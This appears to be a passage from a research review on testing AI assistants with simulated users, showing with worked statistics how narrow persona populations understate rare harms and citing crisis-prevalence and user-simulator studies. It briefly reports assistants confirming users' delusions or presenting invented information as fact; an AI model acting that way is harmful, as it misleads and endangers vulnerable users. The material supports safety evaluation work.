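Stereotyping of this kind increases the variance between groups and shrinks the variance within them, so the SD ratio can stay close to 1. Suppose two equally large groups of real people average 4 and 6 on a ten-point scale, each with a standard deviation of 2. The total variance is 1 between the groups plus 4 within them, or 5. If a simulation moves the averages to 3 and 7 and cuts each group's standard deviation to 0.5, the total variance is 4 + 0.25 = 4.25, and the SD ratio is 0.92. But if the scores in each group follow a bell curve, about 9% of the real people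 score below 2, compared with about 1% of the simulated ones. Such stereotyping may also be why simulated answers vary more than their accuracy justifies.

Stereotypes do not explain every case. On Xiao and colleagues' moral scenarios, personas answered alike because their descriptions hardly affected the answers. A persona's political ideology accounted for at most 0.5% of the variance in any model's answers. In one example, Qwen3-32B's most conservative and most liberal personas both clustered on the middle rating of a socially sensitive question. No other attribute dominated either. The strongest of ideology, gender, country and class usually contributed 29% to 41% of the variance that the four explained together, not far above an even split of 25%.

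If models neglect their personas, training them to play characters might seem the obvious cure. Xiao and colleagues compared models before and after such training:

| Model | Coverage, personality | Effective options, moral scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 2.99 |
| After role-play fine-tuning (CoSER-Llama-8B) | 0.16 | 4.27 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 1.83 |
| After role-play fine-tuning (CoSER-Qwen-32B) | 0.56 | 1.95 |
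| After further training by reward (HER-32B) | 0.38 | 3.21 |

Coverage of the human range fell at every step, but the other measures did not always follow. Fine-tuning also reduced the number of dimensions and the range of answers on the personality test. Reward training then raised both above Qwen3-32B's levels, but the added variety was in answers that few real people give. On the moral scenarios, every step widened the range of answers. Without human answers for comparison, it is impossible to tell whether that was an improvement.

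The comparison is also limited because all the starting models were already assistants, so it shows the effect of extra role-play training and not of post-training as a whole. Xiao and colleagues also trained CoSER-Qwen-32B themselves to approximate an intermediate stage of HER-32B, so the last two steps are only an approximate record of how HER-32B developed.

### A sensible answer attracts everyone

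Some questions have an answer that looks correct, and assistants learn to give correct answers. Suppose the developer of the diet assistant asks each simulated user what she does when the calorie target makes her dizzy. Most personas may well give the sensible response, which is to eat something and call a doctor, but the users who come to serious harm are likely to be those who keep to the target.

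Both base models and assistants also struggle to "unknow" things a given persona would not know, or to attempt a problem by a realistically wrong method, according to Kang and colleagues. Base models reproduce many typical human mistakes, but usually less often than people make them.

For *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, Gürkan Özkan tested how strongly simulated people converge on one choice. He created a character from each of 2,414 Turkish respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. Each character had the respondent's demographic details, actual answers about values and a short first-person description. 77% of the characters had a combination of values that no other character shared.

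Özkan then obtained a population's choices in two ways. In the first, 40 characters each independently chose one option in a scenario, and he pooled their choices. In the second, he used no characters and asked the model in a single request what share of the population would choose each option, averaging three attempts. He did this five times for each of four scenarios, for a total of 20 runs.

On average, 69% of the independent characters chose the most popular option, compared with 36% for the top option in the direct request. Measured by entropy, the characters effectively used about 2.2 options and the direct request about 4.3. Özkan counted a run as collapsed if the top option's share was more than 15 percentage points higher with the characters than with the direct request, and 85% of runs did. The main experiment used a Qwen model, and a second model, GLM-5.2, gave a similar result.

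In a larger set of 16 scenarios, some had one rational answer, some involved a trade-off that depended on values or budget, and some were matters of taste or identity. The characters' choices were more concentrated where one answer was rational, with a correlation of 0.55. Different kinds of character also chose most alike in those scenarios and differed most on the trade-offs. But correctness can't be the only cause, because 92% of the runs about taste or identity also collapsed, including those on the food question mentioned earlier. The model seems to have a default answer to most questions, and to favor it more strongly when that answer looks right.

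A persona can weaken the default without removing it. When GLM-5.2 played 60 travellers booking a flight, 80% took the cheapest option. High-income travellers chose comfort more often than middle-income travellers (32% compared with 7%), but most high-income travellers still took the cheapest option.

The comparison between 69% and 36% has a serious weakness because both figures come from the model, not from Turkish people. On survey questions with known answers, direct requests of the same kind produced too much spread, with SD ratios between 1.26 and 1.37, so the comparison may exaggerate how far the characters fell short of real variety.

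Özkan checked the simulated voters against one real outcome, a past national election. The largest party had won 42.6% of the vote, but 88.0% of the simulated voters chose it, even though the question had no correct answer. Özkan's explanation is that the survey recorded people's values but not the things that decided their votes, which were their identities and their opinions of candidates. Supporters of two very different parties therefore had nearly identical personas, and the model made the same best guess for most of them.

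## How far can a narrow population understate rare harm?

A simulated population that is 7% too narrow can miss half the cases of a rare harm, and one as narrow as those in most survey tests can miss almost all of them. Both estimates come from a simple model of vulnerability. Other assumptions can make the error smaller or larger, or turn it into an overestimate.

### Harm above a threshold

As an illustration, suppose each user of the diet assistant has a score V that measures a vulnerability, such as a tendency to take dieting too far. Suppose also that V follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and an SD of 1, and that the calorie target severely harms everyone whose V is above 3. It would then severely harm about 1,350 users in every million.

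Now suppose that a simulation has the right mean but an SD ratio of r. The threshold then lies 3 ÷ r simulated SDs above the mean, so

simulated harm rate = P(Z > 3 ÷ r)

where Z follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and an SD of 1. An SD ratio of 0.6 puts the threshold 5 simulated SDs out, and only 0.3 people in a million lie beyond that point. The table shows how many people per million would come to harm at this and other illustrative thresholds.

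| Harm begins at | Real people | SD ratio 0.93 | SD ratio 0.8 | SD ratio 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V = 1 | 158,700 | 141,100 | 105,600 | 47,800 |
| V = 2 | 22,800 | 15,800 | 6,200 | 430 |
| V = 3 | 1,350 | 630 | 88 | 0.3 |
| V = 4 | 32 | 8.5 | 0.3 | 0.00001 |

The same narrowing understates rarer harms much more. An SD ratio of 0.8 removes a third of the cases when harm begins 1 SD from the mean, but 93% when it begins at 3 SDs and 99% when it begins at 4. The tail of a bell curve shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−t²/2), where t is the distance from the mean in SDs. Moving the threshold from 3 SDs to 5 changes the exponent from −4.5 to −12.5, and that change alone shrinks the tail by a factor of about 3,000.

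Climate scientists have the same problem with heatwaves. *An Introduction to Trends in Extreme Weather and Climate Events* (Meehl, Karl and colleagues, 2000) reports that beyond about one SD from the mean, a change in spread affects the frequency of extremes more than an equal change in the mean. For a normal distribution and a threshold t SDs above the mean, a small change in the SD has t times the effect of an equal change in the mean, so three times the effect at 3 SDs.

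In three of the four survey datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, the median SD ratio was 0.63 or lower. At a ratio of 0.63, the illustrative simulation would show about 1 harmed person per million instead of 1,350. Those ratios describe survey answers, though, and a model might simulate vulnerability to harm better or worse than it simulates opinions.

When a product is widely used, a simulation can miss many harmed people. With ten million users, 13,500 people would be harmed in the illustration, but a simulation with an SD ratio of 0.6 would predict three. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that language models are used so much that events in their outputs that nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent afterwards.

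### Harm that grows with vulnerability

Harm may also grow gradually, with no threshold at all. Suppose that a person's harm equals e^(2V), again as an illustration. Someone of average vulnerability suffers 1 unit of harm, someone one SD above average suffers 7.4, and someone three SDs above suffers 403. For a bell curve centred on 0,

mean harm = e^(2 × SD²)

which gives 7.39 for the real population and 2.05 for a simulation with an SD ratio of 0.6. The simulation understates the average by a factor of 3.6, even though it assigns the right harm to each level of vulnerability.

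An example with two people shows why. If their V scores are −1 and 1, they suffer 0.14 and 7.39 units of harm, an average of 3.76. If their scores are −0.6 and 0.6, the average harm falls to 1.81, although the average vulnerability is still 0. Moving the scores closer together reduces the more vulnerable person's harm by far more than it increases the other's. In general, when a curve bends upwards, the average of its values is higher than its value at the average (Jensen's inequality).

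Denny (2019), in *Performance in a variable world*, applies the rule to an imaginary animal whose metabolic rate depends on its temperature. The rate is 4.8 watts per kilogram at a constant 26°C. If the temperature alternates between 21°C and 31°C, the average is still 26°C but the average metabolic rate is lower, because the curve bends downwards there. Near the coldest temperature the animal can survive, the curve bends upwards and variation raises the average. Denny gives an approximation that covers both cases, which for harm reads

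mean harm ≈ harm at the mean of V + ½ × curvature × variance

The curvature of e^(2V) at the mean is 4, so the formula gives 3 for the real population and 1.72 for the simulated one. It correctly gives the real population the higher value, but both values are too low. Denny warns that the formula can be badly wrong when the variation is wide.

If harm is linear in V, its curvature is zero, so narrowing the population doesn't change average harm. For instance, if harm is 3 + 2V, mean harm is 3 whatever the spread of V. The simulation would still understate the worst cases, but a developer who needed only the average could use it safely.

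Real curves can't rise exponentially forever. *The revised Green et al., Paranoid Thoughts Scale (R-GPTS)* gives the expected score on a questionnaire about persecution at different levels of underlying paranoia. The expected score is 19.1 at the average level, 42.6 at one SD above and 74.1 at two. It rises increasingly fast up to about 1.5 SDs above average, then begins to level off. *Working with Convex Responses* points out that such a limit gives the response a thinner tail than the trait behind it, which weakens the case for a large bias. If harm in the illustration were capped at 100 units, the real mean would fall from 7.39 to 5.64 while the simulated mean would stay at 2.05, so the understatement would shrink from 3.6-fold to 2.7-fold.

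### Undrawn and unproducible users

A test can miss vulnerable users because chance left them out of the simulation or because the simulation could never have produced them, and the results look the same in both cases.

Suppose 0.07% of users belong to a vulnerable group, a share similar to measured rates for some mental health emergencies. In a perfect simulation, each persona has a 99.93% chance of falling outside the group, so the chance that 1,000 personas include nobody from it is 0.9993^1000, or about 50%. With 4,300 personas, the chance falls to 5%. If the product harms only one in ten members of the group, a 95% chance of including a harmed persona requires about 43,000 personas, which is expensive but possible.

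If a simulation can never produce a certain kind of user, adding personas only produces more of the other kinds. The narrow population with an SD ratio of 0.6 is nearly as bad. Finding one person with V above 3 would take about 3.5 million simulated people, on average, compared with about 740 real people. Even with unlimited personas, the estimate would settle at 0.3 per million rather than 1,350.

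Better sampling doesn't remove this limit. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) introduces a method for estimating how often a model produces behaviour too rare to measure by ordinary sampling, and the method returns fewer estimates of zero. Applied to a narrow simulation, it could at best estimate how often the behaviour occurs in that simulation.

Copying personas from a survey can make the survey's chance omissions permanent. *Generating Feasible and Diverse Synthetic Populations Using Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a population with 264,005 distinct combinations of traits. A sample from it contained only 30,820 of them, or 11.67%, which covered about 56% of the people. Resampling the same records can never produce the combinations that belong to the other 44%.

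Statisticians use "sampling zeros" for combinations of features that exist in the population but are missing from the sample, and "structural zeros" for combinations that can't exist. *Prediction of rare feature combinations in population synthesis* (2019) proposes generative models that give some probability to sampling zeros while keeping the probability of structural zeros low. A collapsed simulation wrongly gives no probability to some combinations that real people have.

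A developer can enlarge the simulated population to check whether people are missing by chance or because the generator can't produce them. Paglieri and colleagues compared 100 personas from each of several methods with 1,000 real answers to a personality questionnaire. Their best generator covered 62.9% of the human range, and personas based on American demographic statistics covered 51.5%. Some of the gap may be due to chance, since 100 personas can't cover the whole range. If coverage hardly rises as the population grows, as Xiao and colleagues found with up to 1,100 personas, the generator probably can't produce the missing people.

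### The rule of three

When doctors have looked for a complication in n patients and not seen it, they can put the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its rate at about 3 ÷ n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients.

The rule comes from asking how high the rate p could be if zero cases still had a 5% chance:

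(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

If none of 1,000 simulated dieters comes to harm, the rule allows a rate of up to 3,000 per million. The real rate in the threshold illustration, 1,350 per million, is within that bound, but the bound offers little reassurance. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* says the rule also applies to subgroups. The bound is looser for them because they contain fewer personas. If 40 of the 1,000 personas have an eating disorder and none comes to harm, the rate in that group could still be as high as about 7%.

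The developer may therefore simulate 100,000 people. With an SD ratio of 0.6, there is a 97% chance that none of them has a V above 3. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of 30 per million, which is 45 times too low for real patients because it is valid only for the simulated population. Simulating more people makes the developer more confident of this false conclusion, whereas sampling more real patients would bring the estimate closer to the truth.

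*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see a count of zero to ask how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for harm. Adding people to a simulation is easy, so the thoroughness of the search deserves most of the scrutiny.

The same false precision affects averages. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, give an example in which the true average is 0.4 and the simulated one is 0.6. The confidence interval is too wide to be useful with six or fewer simulated answers, but with 18 or more it is narrow and excludes the true average.

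They solve this by limiting the number of simulated answers. They take questions that people have already answered, find how many simulated answers can be used before the intervals miss the human averages too often, and apply that limit to new questions. They also use the limit to estimate how many real people a model is worth. GPT-4o was worth about 58 respondents on American opinion questions, the most of eight models. On school mathematics questions, every model was worth about 20 or fewer. If a harm never appeared among 58 respondents, the rule of three would put the upper bound on its rate at about 5%, which is far too loose for a rare harm. The bound may need to be even higher, because the 58 measures how well the model reproduces averages, not extremes.

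A developer can also state how likely it is that the simulation can't show a harm. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, recommend combining a count of zero with prior knowledge, and argue that it is better to be candid than conservative. Suppose the developer starts with a 60% chance that the calorie target is harmless, a 20% chance that it harms 1,350 people per million and the simulation can show it, and a 20% chance that it harms as many but the simulation can't show it. After 100,000 simulated users without a single case, the second possibility is practically excluded, because it would have produced about 135 cases. The chance of harm is now 20 ÷ 80, or 25%, and simulating ten million more users would not change it.

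### Heavy tails, shifted averages and combined traits

Many traits don't follow a bell curve. *Advances in understanding and treating persecutory delusions* describes paranoid thoughts as following an exponential distribution in the general population, with most people near the bottom and a long tail above. In *Computerised adaptive testing across the paranoia continuum*, 10,382 British adults had a mean persecution score of 9.7 on a scale from 0 to 40, with an SD of 11.5. A bell curve with that mean and SD would put a fifth of people below zero, the lowest possible score.

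If vulnerability in the illustration followed an exponential distribution, about 18,300 people per million would lie more than three SDs above the mean. A simulation that kept this shape but shrank every distance from the mean to 60% of its original size would show about 2,500. It would understate the group's size sevenfold, compared with 4,700-fold under the bell curve, but it would miss more people, 15,800 per million instead of 1,350.

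A simulation might also fail to reproduce the shape of the human distribution. A bell curve with exactly the right mean and SD would put 1,350 people per million in the tail instead of 18,300, a 14-fold understatement even though the SD ratio is 1. The skewness of simulated answers follows that of human answers only loosely, or not at all, so a developer can't assume that the simulated tail has the right shape.

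The simulated mean may be wrong too. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites research in which simulated answers had low variance and a strong bias, whose direction varied unpredictably by topic. A shift towards vulnerability can offset the narrowing. In the threshold illustration, an SD ratio of 0.8 gives the correct 1,350 per million if the simulated mean is also 0.6 too high. But the two errors cancel only at that threshold. In the same simulation, harm that begins at 2 would look nearly twice as common as it is, and harm that begins at 4 would look a third as common.

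A shift of ordinary size is also unlikely to make up for the narrow spread. In the mega-study of digital twins, the simulated and human averages typically differed by 0.35 human SDs. Combining that shift with the study's median SD ratio of 0.63 gives 13 harmed people per million if the shift is towards vulnerability and 0.05 if it is away from it.

Correcting only the spread can leave a large error in either direction. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on people's earlier answers, the median SD ratio rose from 0.63 to 0.93, according to Ahn and colleagues. But the average gap between simulated and human means grew from 8.6 to 20.3 points on a 100-point scale. If human answers have an SD of about 25 points, a 20-point shift is 0.8 SDs. In the threshold illustration, the simulation would then show either 9,000 or 22 harmed people per million, depending on the direction of the shift.

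Errors multiply when harm requires several traits at once. Suppose the calorie target harms only people who are more than two SDs above average in both discipline and anxiety, and the two traits are unrelated. About 520 people per million qualify. With an SD ratio of 0.6 on each trait, the simulation includes only about 0.2 per million. Narrowing reduces the count 53-fold for one trait and about 2,800-fold for the pair.

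The estimate also depends on the correlation between the traits. If discipline and anxiety have a correlation of 0.5 in real people, about 4,050 per million are extreme in both. A simulation with the correct spread on each trait but no correlation between them would show only 520. If the simulated traits had that correlation and the real ones did not, the harm would look eight times too common. Simulated answers are often too strongly correlated, so getting the correlation wrong can raise an estimate as well as lower it.

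### When a simulation overstates harm

Narrowing the population exaggerates a harm that affects most people. If the calorie target harms everyone whose V is above −1, it harms 84% of real users. In a simulation with an SD ratio of 0.6, the figure is 95%, because the simulation has too few resilient people with V below −1. If the threshold is exactly at the mean, narrowing has no effect and both figures are 50%. Narrowing can also overstate average harm when harm rises quickly at first and then levels off, because the curve is concave, which reverses the direction of Jensen's inequality.

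Too much spread causes false alarms. With an SD ratio of 1.25, the simulation puts 8,200 people per million above the threshold of 3, six times the real number. When Özkan asked a model directly for the distribution of answers in a population, the SD ratios were between 1.26 and 1.37, which would overstate the illustrative harm 6- to 11-fold.

A false alarm could lead a developer to withdraw useful advice, but someone can check it by reading the simulated cases behind it, which isn't possible when the simulation misses a harm. Underestimating the spread also distorts the count more than overestimating it by the same factor. Dividing the correct spread by 1.25 reduces the count 15-fold, while multiplying it by 1.25 raises the count only sixfold.

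### Two versions and two rankings

The version of a product that is best for the average user can differ from the one that is best for the worst-off users. To compare results for the worst-off, researchers often use conditional value at risk (CVaR), which *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) defines as the average result in a specified worst fraction of cases.

*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) used this measure to compare eleven models on 901 socially sensitive prompts, with other models judging the answers. Models usually ranked the same by average risk score as by score on their worst 5% of prompts, with only one of the 55 possible pairs reversed. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a slightly higher average than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.463 against 0.449) but a lower score on its worst 5% (3.50 against 3.78). This difference may be due to chance, since some closely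 ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. The worst cases in this test were also prompts rather than users.

A reversal is more likely when a change helps most people a little and hurts a few badly. Suppose general tips raise every user's wellbeing by 0.10 points, while the calorie target raises it by 0.20 points for most users but lowers it by 5 points for those with V above 3. The table compares these two invented versions, assuming enough simulated people to make chance unimportant.

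| Change in wellbeing | General tips | Calorie target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average, real users | +0.10 | +0.19 |
| Worst-off 0.1%, real users | +0.10 | −5.00 |
| Worst-off 0.1%, SD ratio 0.93 | +0.10 | −3.07 |
| Worst-off 0.1%, SD ratio 0.8 | +0.10 | −0.26 |
| Worst-off 0.1%, SD ratio 0.6 | +0.10 | +0.20 |

The calorie target is better for the average user but much worse for the worst-off 0.1%. A developer must weigh these effects against each other, but a simulation with an SD ratio of 0.6 hides the tradeoff because the calorie target appears better on both measures. The simulation ranks the versions correctly for the worst-off 0.1% only if its SD ratio is above about 0.73. With 1,000 personas, the worst-off 0.1% is a single persona, and even a simulation with the full human spread has a 26% chance of containing nobody whom the calorie target harms.

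## Who are the rare users at risk, and do tests with simulated users miss them?

In a given week, about two in a thousand ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal planning. A simulated population of ordinary size would contain very few such people even if it matched real users perfectly. Simulated users are also more polite and forthcoming than real ones, which probably makes an assistant look safer than it is. Nobody seems to have measured how much severe harm tests with simulated users miss.

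### How many users show signs of crisis

The ChatGPT figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates the share of weekly users and the share of all messages that showed signs of three kinds of trouble. For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude models rate 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. One rating was for "reality distortion potential", or whether the conversation could leave the user with false beliefs. It is severe if the assistant confirms a delusion or presents invented information as fact. Another rating was for the user's vulnerability, which is severe if the user is in acute crisis or may be in immediate danger.

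| Sign | Source | Share of users in a week | Share of messages | Share of conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Possible psychosis or mania | OpenAI | 0.07% | 0.01% | |
| Suicidal planning or intent | OpenAI | 0.15% | 0.05%* | |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | OpenAI | 0.15% | 0.03% | |
| Severe vulnerability | Sharma and colleagues | | | about 0.33% |
| Severe reality distortion potential | Sharma and colleagues | | | 0.076% |

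*The message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

The 0.07% and the 0.076% are similar only by coincidence, because one is a share of people and the other a share of conversations. The unit matters because, in OpenAI's data, signs of psychosis or mania are seven times as common among users as among messages. The period matters too. If the same people showed these signs every week, the yearly figure would also be 0.07%, but if they were different people each week, it would be about 3.6%.

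A small percentage of a very large user base is still many people. Platformer calculated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users was 560,000 people. The user base has since passed 900 million, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. At the same rate, that would be 630,000 people. But a developer who simulates 1,000 typical users should expect only one or two with suicidal plans.

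OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its estimates considerably, and compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. Suppose 700 users in a million are in crisis, and a detector catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging one in 1,000 of the others. It flags 693 people in crisis and 999 who are not, so the raw count gives a prevalence of 0.17% instead of the true 0.07%. If the detector wrongly flagged only one in 10,000, the raw count would give 0.08%, yet both detectors would look excellent in an ordinary accuracy test.

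The Claude figures have a similar weakness. Sharma and colleagues compared the ratings with human ones and found that over 95% were within one level. But the scale has only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe), so a moderate case rated as severe still counts as agreement. Such errors could easily change a rate of 0.076%. An earlier screening step also missed about a tenth of the conversations that should have been rated.

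Risk varies widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, as did about 5% of those on health and wellness. For software development, which made up around 40% of all use, the figure was below 1%. A diet assistant would therefore probably have a higher share of risky conversations than a general assistant. But its developer can't use these figures to estimate the size of the main risk group, because none of them covers eating disorders.

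Many of the people at risk may also have no diagnosis. Dolan (2026), in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*, reports that 61% of the cases at one large medical centre were patients in their first episode of psychosis. That figure alone doesn't show that first episodes are riskier, since that depends on how common they are among all psychosis patients. But it suggests a problem for simulation, because a person who has never had an episode has nothing in her records to distinguish her, and a persona built from those records would look like anyone else's. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, also mentions anecdotal reports of delusions in chatbot users with no earlier mental illness.

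### Signs of distress and actual harm

None of these percentages is a rate of harm. A user who shows signs of mania may have been manic before opening ChatGPT, and the conversation may have helped. To estimate harm, a developer also needs the conditional harm rate, which is the share of the group that the assistant makes worse:

harmed share of all users = prevalence × conditional harm rate

If the assistant harms one in 100 of the users who show signs of psychosis or mania, it harms 7 people per million users each week, or 70 if it harms one in ten. We can't tell from OpenAI's figures which rate is more accurate, and the figures leave out people who are harmed without showing any of these signs.

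Sharma and colleagues come a little closer, because they also looked for evidence that distortion had actually occurred. They found that users adopted a false belief the assistant had encouraged and acted on it in 0.048% of conversations. In 0.018%, users did something they regretted or that was out of character, such as sending a message the assistant had written. They regard these figures as lower bounds, since someone who regrets following advice may never return to say so. The figures still aren't rates of severe harm, because they can include something as minor as an embarrassing text message, and there is no comparison group to show what the same users would have believed or done without Claude.

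Severe cases are known mainly from news reports and lawsuits. Digital Trends, citing The Wall Street Journal, lists at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting linked to long ChatGPT conversations in 2025. It notes that such links don't prove the chatbot was the cause. Nor can we calculate a rate from such a list, because nobody outside the companies knows how many similar users had similar conversations and came to no harm. Mills Rodrigo blames much of this ignorance on the companies' secrecy.

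### Simulated customers are too easy to serve

The best comparisons of real and simulated users come from ordinary tasks, such as changing a flight. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play customers in 165 customer service tasks and gave the same tasks to 31 user simulators. The people and the simulators dealt with the same AI agent. The table compares the people with GPT-4o, one of the simulators.

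| Share of the user's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| are short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| are polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| switch to a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with real people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, completing up to 77.8%, an effect Zhou and colleagues call an "easy mode". Simulated customers volunteered the details the agent needed, and when it made a mistake, they tended to try something else politely where a real customer might complain. Four simulators trained specially to imitate people gave lower success rates than real people did, but the researchers attribute this to trouble following the task instructions.

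Models newer than GPT-4o have not solved the problem. On a 100-point score for matching people's communication style, different groups of people matched each other at 87, while GPT-5.1 scored 47 and GPT-4o scored 32. Simulators also rated conversations more generously than people did. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as the human customers, its overall scores were higher by 18% of the rating scale. A developer who asks simulated dieters how the advice worked out for them may therefore get overly favorable answers.

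These differences matter for safety. If a simulated dieter readily discloses her eating disorder, the assistant has a chance to drop the calorie target, but a real dieter may not disclose it. The evidence for this is indirect, because the participants were playing a part and the researchers identified politeness and uncertainty by matching words. The researchers also caution that the results may not carry over to clinical or open-ended social conversations.

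Simulated users may be least realistic when the assistant behaves badly, which is when a safety test most needs them to be realistic. *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026) describes a Google experiment in which people shopped for clothes with one of two AI assistants. One was helpful, while the other misread requests and searched poorly. People who got the bad assistant became annoyed, but a simulator given only written instructions on how to behave stayed unnaturally polite and patient. Simulators that had learned from human conversations with the good assistant did become more frustrated with the bad one, although software could still recognise nearly all of their conversations as artificial.

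Some researchers who build simulators for safety testing try to avoid these faults. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues told their simulator to write briefly and disclose things gradually, and they altered its typing to look more casual. Five of their own experts then rated the simulated users' realism from 1 to 10. Such ratings can catch a message that no person would write, but they are much less likely to catch a lack of variety, because each conversation can look realistic even if they all resemble one another.

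### Some groups are simulated worse than others

A simulation that is accurate for most users can still be wrong about a particular group. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 retail tasks from the same set that Zhou and colleagues used. They chose the tasks by running each one five times with a simulated user and picking three at each level of success, from zero to five, so the agent's average success rate with simulated users was 50% by design.

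With white Americans who speak Standard American English, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time, almost the same rate as in the simulation. With Black Americans who speak African American Vernacular English, it succeeded 39.4% of the time. Among those aged 55 and over, the gap widened to 19 percentage points.

Seshadri and colleagues also calculated how far the simulated and real success rates differed at each level of difficulty. The average difference was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 18 to 34, it was 13.0 for Standard American English speakers and 18.9 for both African American Vernacular English speakers and Indian participants. So even for the best-matched group, the simulated and real rates were close only when averaged across difficulty levels. Part of the 11.7-point difference comes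 from the study's design, because the hardest tasks were those the agent had failed in all five simulated runs, and real people could only do as well or better.

Conversations with real people also failed for different reasons than those with simulated users. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and traced 62.2% of the failures with real people to the user alone, for example to a misunderstanding, compared with 40.0% of those with simulated users. A developer who looked only at the simulated failures would spend too much effort on the agent's mistakes and too little on how it handles confused users.

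People with a lot of AI experience are another group that models simulate poorly. In *PrivacySim*, Flemings and Annavaram (2026) asked models to predict which information each of 1,000 participants from five published privacy studies would share, or would accept an AI system sharing. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 40.4% of the time. The table groups participants by their AI experience and concern about privacy, and shows the average accuracy of four leading models, first with no information about the person and then with a persona.

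| AI experience | Privacy concern | Without persona | With persona |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | High | 33.9% | 37.3% |
| High | Low | 35.4% | 36.5% |
| Medium | High | 33.9% | 42.4% |
| Medium | Medium | 39.9% | 41.5% |
| Low | Low | 36.0% | 39.3% |

Without a persona, the models did best on people with average privacy concern and average experience with AI, because in their written reasoning they usually assumed an average user and applied common privacy norms. A persona improved the predictions by 8.5 points for worried people with medium experience, but by only 1.1 points for unworried people with high experience. Flemings and Annavaram suspect that models take experience with AI as a sign of willingness to share, when many experienced users are more cautious than that.

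The differences between the groups are modest, and the study measures how accurately models simulate individuals, not how much the simulated users vary. It is relevant because many of the reported cases of severe harm followed very long conversations. If heavy users are over-represented among people who are harmed, models may be worst at simulating some of the most important users. No study has tested that connection directly, and a person can be experienced with AI without being vulnerable.

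### Judges who don't know who is asking

Even when the simulated population includes a vulnerable user, the scoring can miss the harm. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) gives an example similar to the diet assistant. A user asks how to get in shape for a big event, and the assistant suggests a moderate calorie deficit, with at least 1,200 calories eaten a day. This is reasonable advice for a healthy 27-year-old runner but could be dangerous for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia. Anyone who judges the answer without knowing who asked will probably call it safe.

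To measure the effect, the researchers wrote 48 questions about health and money, modelled on Reddit posts. The questions revealed nothing about the person asking. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered them. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice then invented clients with low, medium and high vulnerability, who differed in traits such as income, illness and social support. OpenAI's o3 scored each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once for a generic user and again for specific clients. The table averages the scores that Kempermann and colleagues report for the three assistants.

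| Who the judge thinks is asking | Health advice | Financial advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A generic user | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| A client with low vulnerability | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| A client with medium vulnerability | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| A client with high vulnerability | 2.9 | 3.0 |

The answers were the same in every row, so the scores differed only because of what the judge knew. For highly vulnerable clients, the score fell by about two points, from "safe" to "somewhat unsafe". An overall average would hide this drop, because few users are highly vulnerable.

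Real users often say something about themselves, which might let the assistant adapt its advice. In a second experiment, the researchers added one, three or five facts about the client to each question. They took the facts either from a list of what users said they would be most likely to mention or from a list of what professionals considered most relevant to safety. With five facts, the scores for highly vulnerable clients rose from about 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score for a generic user. The choice of list made no significant difference, because the two lists were nearly the same. On health questions, an average of 4.5 of the top five facts appeared on both.

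The size of these gaps is uncertain. Kempermann and colleagues didn't check the judge against human experts, and a model told that a client is vulnerable may mark down any answer, even a good one. There were only three clients at each level of vulnerability for each theme, and each conversation was a single question and answer. Still, the scores fell for all three assistants and in both subjects. Simulation can also partly solve the problem of undisclosed vulnerability, because a developer who wrote the personas can show the judge everything about each one, while a company that studies real conversations usually knows only what its users have revealed.

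### The missing comparison

No study seems to have compared how often the same assistant severely harms simulated users and real ones. Such a study would be hard to run. If an assistant severely harmed 7 users per million, researchers would have to follow about 430,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. They would also need a comparison group to show that the assistant was responsible, and they couldn't ethically give vulnerable people advice they expected to be dangerous.

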